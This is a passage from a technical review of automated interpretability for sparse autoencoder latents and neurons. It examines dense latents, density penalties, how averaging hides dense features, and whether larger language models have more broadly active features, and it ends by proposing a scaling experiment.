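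Less systematic observations agree, and suggest that the number of latents an SAE can use per token matters. In 2024, Anthropic examined an SAE that kept 100 latents per token and found dozens that were active on more than one token in ten, which it judged largely uninterpretable. The densest latents didn't seem to be a problem in an SAE that kept 20. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports many dense latents in GPT-2 small SAEs that kept 512 per token. They were noticeably less interpretable on informal inspection, but average explanation scores only partly reflected this.

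Jedryszek and Crook (2026) make a stronger claim with less evidence in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They examined an SAE for Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures, to find out whether latents that recur across training runs are easier to interpret. Their first comparison found no difference, which they attribute to having drawn both groups from a high-frequency band "where almost no latent is crisply interpretable". They give no figures for that band.

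They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the intruder task on 141 of them and reached the pass mark of 50% accuracy on 17. Most of these less frequent latents failed too, so high frequency can't be the only reason latents fail.

The judge may also have been unable to recognise what the frequent latents had in common. It relied largely on which amino acids were marked, and was slightly less accurate (34.3%) than a simple rule that used only amino acid identity (36.3%). No amino acid makes up much more than a tenth of the residues in typical proteins, so a latent active on 30% of residues can't track just one amino acid. If it tracked a structural property shared by many amino acids, this judge would probably miss it.

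The finding covers one layer of one protein model and one judge, with no human ratings. The SAE is also unusual because it keeps 256 of only 2,048 latents per residue. Its average latent therefore has a density of about 12.5%, which is already dense by Sun and colleagues' threshold. The result is consistent with the decline in Gemma, but it doesn't show how steep the decline should be in a language model or where it begins.

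### Penalising high density

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) treats dense latents as a failure of sparse training, arguing that latents active on many, possibly unrelated, patterns are uninformative. A low median density can hide dense latents. The median latent in the paper's own SAEs was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for a standard TopK design, but these SAEs tended to have more latents active on over 10% of tokens.

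Smith and colleagues traced the problem to the usual penalty for JumpReLU SAEs, which counts active latents. If latent *i* is active on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens, the average penalty is proportional to the sum of all the *p*ᵢ. A latent active on half of all tokens costs the same as 500 latents active on 0.1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the density:

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

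Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *p*₀ is the density at which the extra term equals the original one. With *p*₀ at 10%, the extra term raises the penalty by 1% for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens and makes it six times as large for one active on 50%.

The new penalty largely eliminated high-density latents and left the rest of the density histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction became slightly worse at a given number of active latents, but still compared well with that of TopK and gated SAEs. Unweighted average explanation scores showed no clear pattern. When the scores were weighted by latent density, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, although gated SAEs did best when few latents were active.

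Higher scores don't prove that the penalty helps. Suppose an SAE replaces one latent active on 50% of tokens with five that are active on 10% each and never overlap. The old penalty is the same either way. With *p*₀ at 10%, the new one falls from 3λ to λ, so training with it favors the split even if the five latents are no easier to understand. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of Smith and colleagues' report that covers the penalty, a reader objected that splitting a truly dense feature could improve scores while moving the SAE further from what the model represents. One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible".

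Sun and colleagues' retraining test supports that objection, because a penalty can only change how the SAE represents the dense subspace, not remove it from the subject model. Smith and colleagues didn't test the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering, which might have revealed a harmful split. The penalty is still useful for someone who wants fewer vague latents to read, but a higher score after applying it is weak evidence that the SAE describes the model better.

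### How dense features drop out of averages

An ordinary average gives every latent equal weight, so it barely registers the dense ones. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 latents, of which 50 are active on an average token. If 100 latents have a density of 20%, they supply 20 of those 50. Let their explanations score 0.2 and all others 0.8:

| Average | All latents | Without the 100 dense latents |
|---|---|---|
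| Each latent counts equally | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted by density | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The weighted average better reflects what someone sees when they look up the latents active on a random token. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both.

Some pipelines also remove dense features before scoring. Jedryszek and Crook discard latents with an activation density above 0.85, but the frequency band they chose excludes far more, with 40% of latents above it and 20% below. If all the latents above the band failed and those below passed at the same rate as those inside, the pass rate would fall from 12% to about 7%. Pipelines also commonly exclude rarely active latents. Smith and colleagues' earlier work excluded those that were active too rarely to supply enough examples.

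A test that needs silent passages, in which the feature never activates, can exclude dense features without a stated cut-off. A corpus of 10 million tokens contains 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. If a feature were active on a random 30% of tokens, only three or four of those passages would be silent, and a test that needs 100 would have to skip the feature. Real activations cluster, so the true number is usually higher, but it falls quickly as density rises.

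If the pipeline doesn't check that a feature is inactive in the passages meant to be silent, dense features are still scored, but with a faulty test. In the Boltz-1 study, the latent being tested was active somewhere in the supposed intruder in 5.8% of trials, mostly for the densest latents. One latent had this problem in 22 of its 24 trials. It failed overall but reached the pass mark on the two clean trials. The problem had a negligible effect on the study's average accuracy.

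Scoring individual tokens avoids a shortage of either active or silent examples. If a feature is active on 20% of tokens, a random sample of 100 tokens contains about 20 active and 80 silent ones, so the main reason for oversampling top-activating examples doesn't apply. The scorer still needs enough surrounding text to judge each token. For a latent that responds to token position, it also needs to know where the token falls in its context.

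## Whether larger models have more broadly active features

If features become more broadly active as subject models grow, top-activating examples cover a smaller share of their activity. Explanations written from those examples could then be worse for larger models, which researchers most want to understand.

If the gap between an explanation's score on top examples and its score on all inputs widened as models grew, that would show that top examples misrepresent larger models more. Falling explanation scores or rising density would not show this, but the available studies mostly measure scores or density.

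### Why scores and density are not enough

Take two hypothetical features, one in a small model and one in a large model, each strongly active on 0.1% of tokens. The small model's feature is weakly active on another 0.1% of tokens, and the large model's on another 1.9%. Each explanation fits all the strong activations, none of the weak ones and no silent tokens. With strong activations of 10 and weak ones of 2, as in the earlier worked example, the scores are:

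| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Recall on strong activations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall on all activations | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Recall weighted by activation | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Correlation, half strong and half random tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, all tokens | 0.98 | 0.76 |

A test on top examples can't tell these explanations apart, and neither can top-and-random sampling. If *q* is the share of active tokens that are strong, the gap between recall on strong activations and recall on all activations is

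$$R_{\text{strong}}-\big(qR_{\text{strong}}+(1-q)R_{\text{weak}}\big)=(1-q)(R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}})$$

The gap is therefore 0.50 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one. But if the large model's explanation also fitted 80% of the weak activations, its gap would be only 0.19, even though the feature is ten times as dense. Higher density adds little to the gap if the extra activations mean the same thing as the strong ones.

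The gap can also narrow because the explanation has become worse everywhere. For example, if recall falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on strong activations and from 0.6 to 0.2 on all activations, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. A comparison across model sizes should therefore report both recall values as well as the gap.

### Falling scores for neurons

OpenAI found in 2023 that scores were lower for larger subject models, and suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht write in their summary that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Neither account gives figures for model size or separates random-only scores from top-and-random scores.

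A fall in top-and-random scores would suggest that explanations fit even the strongest activations less well in larger models. A fall only in random-only scores would suggest that they fit weaker activations less well, but it could also mean that neurons had become less active. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 4% chance of containing no active token if a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and a 73% chance if it is active on 0.1%. Without an active token, the correlation is undefined. If researchers score it as zero, as Bricken and colleagues did, the average score falls when neurons are active less often.

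A larger model can also have a lower average score just because it has more layers. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer and drops by 0.01 with each later layer. A 12-layer model would average 0.245 and a 24-layer model 0.185, even though neurons in the same layer of each model scored the same. Reporting scores by layer would reveal this, though it isn't obvious whether layer 12 of 24 should be compared with layer 12 of 12 or layer 6 of 12.

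OpenAI also raised scores by training subject models with different activation functions, the formulas that convert a neuron's summed input into its activation. Scores for models from different families can therefore differ because of the activation function as well as size. Zimmermann and colleagues found little or no effect of size on interpretability in vision models (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*).

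### Rising scores for SAE latents, even in random models

Scores for SAE latents have gone up with model size. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used fuzzing to score 100 random latents per SAE by AUROC, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer.

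They repeated this with several altered versions of each model:

- The model as it was before training.
- The model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version this included the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and in another the trained embeddings stayed.
- A control that used the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that two instances of the same word had nothing in common.

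AUROC rose with model size for every version except the control, which stayed near chance. Because it rose even in models with random weights, which haven't learned anything from text, the rise isn't good evidence that larger models learn features that are easier to explain. The rise also does little to contradict OpenAI's result, because the two studies explained different kinds of feature and scored them differently.

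Heap and colleagues speculate that latents become more specific as the SAE gets larger. Their SAEs had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, so the largest model's SAEs were eight times as wide as the smallest model's. But when they varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M, also an eightfold range, the standard metrics stayed stable, which gives the idea little support.

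The larger residual stream may also make tokens easier to separate. Random directions typically have cosine similarities of about ±0.044 in 512 dimensions and ±0.016 in 4,096. If random networks mostly preserve differences between tokens, a larger one would produce less interference and perhaps fewer spurious weak activations. This could narrow the gap between top examples and the full distribution, although a trained model might lose the benefit by using the extra dimensions to store more features.

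The random models' latents were simpler than the trained models' latents. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

where *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*. Entropy is zero if only one token activates the latent, and higher if the activation is spread over many. It tended to be lowest for random models and increased in the later layers of trained ones.

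One latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B activates on the token "papers" in all three of the top examples shown, which concern abrasive papers, a proofreading service and the documents needed to drive a vehicle. A fuzzing scorer can do well on such a latent by checking whether the marked word is "papers", without understanding the context.

However, Heap and colleagues calculated entropy from the same maximally activating examples that the explainer read. A latent whose top examples all contain "papers" would have an entropy of zero even if it were also weakly active on many other words. The measure can therefore make latents look simpler than they are, as a score based on top examples can.

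The difference in explanation scores between trained and random models also shrank with size. Bricken and colleagues had found clearly different scores for trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of Pythia-70M, but nearly the same scores for trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B. A good average score on a large model is therefore particularly weak evidence that the SAE has found what the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested one model family and repeated the main measurements with several random seeds only for Pythia-70M.

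### Ninety SAEs on three models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, held the SAE's size fixed instead. They trained 30 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token.

In all three models, SAEBench's automated interpretability score was highest when few latents were active per token and fell gradually as that number rose. The study doesn't claim a trend with model size, which would be hard to establish from three models in two families, each tested at one layer.

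The score is also a poor measure of how well an explanation fits weak activations. Each latent is tested on 14 windows of 21 tokens: two with its strongest activations, two sampled from its other activations in proportion to their strength, and ten chosen at random. An explanation that fits the top two windows, misses the other two active windows and correctly excludes ten silent ones still has an accuracy of 12 out of 14, or 0.86.

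The share of random windows that contain an active token depends on the SAE's sparsity. With 50 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens, so about 6% of random windows would contain an active token if activations were independent. With 820 active, the average latent is active on 5% of tokens, and the share of windows rises to 66%. Comparing a sparse SAE with a dense one therefore means comparing different latents on different mixes of active and inactive text. The test also counts a window as active only if the activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum, which excludes about 10% of active tokens for the exponential feature in earlier examples.

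The study's main question was whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its internal state. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two measures order pairs of SAEs, was 0.30 overall between interpretability and steering scores. It was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B. The 95% confidence intervals for the three models overlap widely in Wang and colleagues' 2026 conference version, so there is no clear effect of model size here either.

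When they instead selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token, SAEs with higher interpretability scores didn't gain more from the selection (the correlation between score and percentage gain was −0.07). So even if explanation scores reliably rose with model size, that would be weak evidence that larger models' latents are more useful for controlling those models.

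### Neurons tend to be active less often in larger models

The clearest measurements of density come from models that use ReLU, where an inactive neuron's output is exactly zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was active. Larger models had more dead neurons, which were never active in over 20 million tokens of varied text, and the rest of their neurons were active less often on average.

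In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. A dead neuron may still respond to something too rare to appear in the sample, but it would then be extremely sparse rather than broadly active.

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time on each of up to five tokens, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. For example, one neuron detected variants of "weather" with different capitalisation and spacing. Top examples would usually give a good description of neurons like these because almost all of their activations have the same cause.

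The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, more than the smaller models, but these were only about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. They therefore don't show that top examples work well for a typical neuron. Voita and colleagues also found, more broadly, that fewer distinct tokens account for most of a neuron's activity in larger models, although the 350-million-parameter model was an exception.

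All of this concerns the first half of the network. The second half had no comparable share of dead neurons, and Voita and colleagues suggest that its more abstract concepts are too numerous for each to have its own neuron. OpenAI suspected that later layers also caused the lower scores in larger models. Larger models could therefore have sparser, simpler neurons in early layers and still have many neurons in later layers that are hard to describe.

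*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) compares trained versions of T5, another language model, that differ only in depth or only in width. The percentage of active neurons was smaller in deeper versions and in wider ones. Many middle layers of the 32-layer version had less than 1% of neurons active, while every layer of the shallower versions had more than 1%.

The number of active neurons can rise even when the percentage falls. If a layer doubles in width and the active share falls from 2% to 1.5%, the number of active neurons rises by half. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern in token embeddings, where the estimated number of active features grew with the embedding's size, but more slowly. Explaining everything active on a token would then mean reading more features, even though each neuron could be active less often.

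### Contrary evidence and the shape of the model

*Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behaviour in LLMs* (2024) appears to conclude the opposite, describing middle-layer representations as "increasingly dense" in larger models. It bases this on a smaller standard deviation in how often a layer's neurons are active.

This standard deviation measures how much neurons differ in how often they are active, not their average frequency. If every neuron in a layer is active on 10% of inputs, the standard deviation is zero and the average is 10%. If half are never active and half are active on 40% of inputs, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points and the average is 20%. The finding suggests that activity is more evenly spread among middle-layer neurons in larger models, but it doesn't show that the average neuron is active more often. An even spread could still matter for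 explanations, because it leaves fewer specialised neurons.

The ratio of width to depth also affects density. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that, among models with the same number of parameters, the share of active neurons rises linearly with this ratio and then levels off. The T5 result for wider models is consistent with this, because those models gained parameters as they got wider while their depth stayed the same. *Sparsing Law* also reports that neurons specialise in similar ways at different model sizes, which suggests that some apparent effects of size may come from changes in shape.

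### Models without exact zeros

Most recent language models don't use ReLU, so their density depends on a choice of threshold. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, studied models whose neurons compute

$$i=(W_u x)\odot\sigma(W_g x)$$

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W*ᵤ and *W*_g are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. The function σ is usually SiLU or GELU. SiLU maps *z* to *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), so an input of −5 gives about −0.03, whereas ReLU gives 0. If every non-zero value counts as active, nearly every neuron is active on nearly every token.

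Szatkowski and colleagues therefore measured how many small values they could set to zero without much reducing a model's accuracy. On each token, they kept just enough of the largest values in a layer to make up a fraction *p* of the sum of all absolute values, and set the rest to zero. With values of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and *p* = 0.8, they would keep 5 and 3 and set the other three values to zero, which is 60% sparsity. They then found the highest sparsity at which the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on nine tasks, including science questions and trivia.

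This critical sparsity tended to increase with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The trend was less regular for Qwen, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to how its width and depth change with size. Critical sparsity was generally highest for *i*, the neuron activations themselves, and varied considerably between tasks.

These results suggest that larger models depend less on the smallest values in each layer. That is evidence against weak activations becoming more important with size, but it doesn't show how often any one neuron is active. If a layer keeps 30% of its values on an average token, every neuron could be broadly active, with its value kept on 30% of tokens, or the same 30% of neurons could be active on every token while the other 70% are never active.

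The method also compares each neuron with others in its layer, not with its own maximum. If other neurons in the layer reach 20, it could remove even the strongest activations of a neuron that never exceeds 1. Testing whether larger models use a neuron's weak activations would require a separate threshold for each neuron. Task accuracy may also stay the same when small changes in the model's predictions change its loss.

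### Why SAE density can't simply be compared

SAE latents do have exact zeros, but their average density depends on settings that the researcher chooses. If an SAE has *M* latents and an average of *L*₀ of them are active on each token, the mean density is

$$\bar p=\frac{L_0}{M}$$

For the smallest and largest subject models in the two studies above, the settings give:

| Subject model | Latents, *M* | Active per token, *L*₀ | Mean density |
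|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 32 | 0.098% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 262,144 | 32 | 0.012% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | About 50 to 820 | 0.3% to 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | About 50 to 820 | 0.3% to 5% |

The Pythia latents become eight times rarer in the largest model, while the Gemma latents have the same average density in both models. Neither result shows whether the subject models' own features become rarer.

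Whether the dictionary size stays fixed or grows with the model, its effect on the latents can be mistaken for an effect of model size. If the larger model represents more concepts, a dictionary of fixed size may have to combine some of them, which would make its latents broader. If the dictionary grows with the model, it may divide concepts more finely and also lower the latents' sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues found for wider SAEs.

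Two SAEs with the same mean density can still be usefully compared, because one may have many more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens. Researchers can also compare how many latents per token SAEs need to preserve their subject models' loss equally well. If this number grows with model size, larger models may have more features active on each token, or their SAEs may be less well trained.

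Building on Sun and colleagues' retraining test, researchers could find the dense latents in models of different sizes and compare how much of the variance in each model's internal state lies along those latents' directions. This comparison would depend less on how an SAE divides the dense subspace, but it would measure the subspace's share of the variance rather than the number of broadly active concepts.

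### An experiment that could settle it

None of the studies above measures how the gap between top examples and the full distribution changes with model size. A direct test could use six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data and with the same activation function. Researchers would train SAEs at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth.

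Researchers should match the SAEs across models in two ways. One set would have the same number of latents, and the same number active per token, in every model. The other would keep the number active per token the same but increase the number of latents in proportion to the width of the residual stream. Versions of the models with random weights would show how much of any trend arises without learning. Repeating the training from three random seeds would give 216 SAEs in total.

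For 500 random latents per SAE, including dense ones, the explainer would write one explanation from top examples and another from examples spread over all activation deciles. The same scorer would test both explanations on new examples from the top 1%, from every decile, and from random silent text and near misses. It would judge one marked token at a time because dense latents have few silent passages. The silent examples are needed because an explanation like "text" would have perfect recall at every activation strength, so it would show no gap between strong and weak activations.

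The main result would be recall on the top 1% minus recall on all activations, and how much this gap changes when the number of parameters increases tenfold. Several outcomes are possible:

| Change as models grow | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Recall falls equally at all strengths | Features are harder to explain overall, not just from top examples |
| Density rises but the gap stays the same | Features are broader, but top examples represent them as well as before |
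| The gap widens only for explanations written from top examples | Top examples increasingly leave out patterns that broader samples reveal |
| The gap widens for both kinds of explanation | Weak activations are harder to describe, or have no pattern |
| The gap widens equally in random models | Learning isn't necessary for the effect |

If the gap widened for both kinds of explanation, intruder detection on the lower deciles could help show whether weak activations had a recognisable pattern that the explanations did not describe.

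To support the claim that top examples misrepresent larger models more, the gap for explanations written from top examples should widen by at least, say, 0.05 per tenfold increase in parameters. This widening should appear with both ways of matching SAEs and be clearly larger in trained models than in random ones. If its confidence interval were entirely below 0.02, that would count against the claim. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results.

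The sample would be large enough to distinguish these outcomes. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across latents, 500 latents at each of three depths would give the trend a standard error of about 0.004 per tenfold increase. Differences between SAE training runs would add to this error, which is the reason for using several seeds.

Scoring would also be affordable. At the earlier estimate of $15 per 1,000 explanations, scoring two explanations for each of 108,000 latents would cost about $3,200, and the extra examples from the top 1% would add somewhat to that. Training would probably take longer than scoring. Wang and colleagues needed about 60 hours on two GPUs to train 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, so 216 SAEs might take a few weeks on similar hardware.

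A parallel test on OPT neurons would avoid the effect of SAE settings, since the neurons' activation density depends only on the subject model. Researchers should report the first and second halves of the network separately because Voita and colleagues found very different patterns in the two. They should also report recall on the strongest activations alongside the gap in recall between strong and weaker ones. Neuron explanations often fit even the top examples poorly, which leaves little room for recall to fall at lower strengths.
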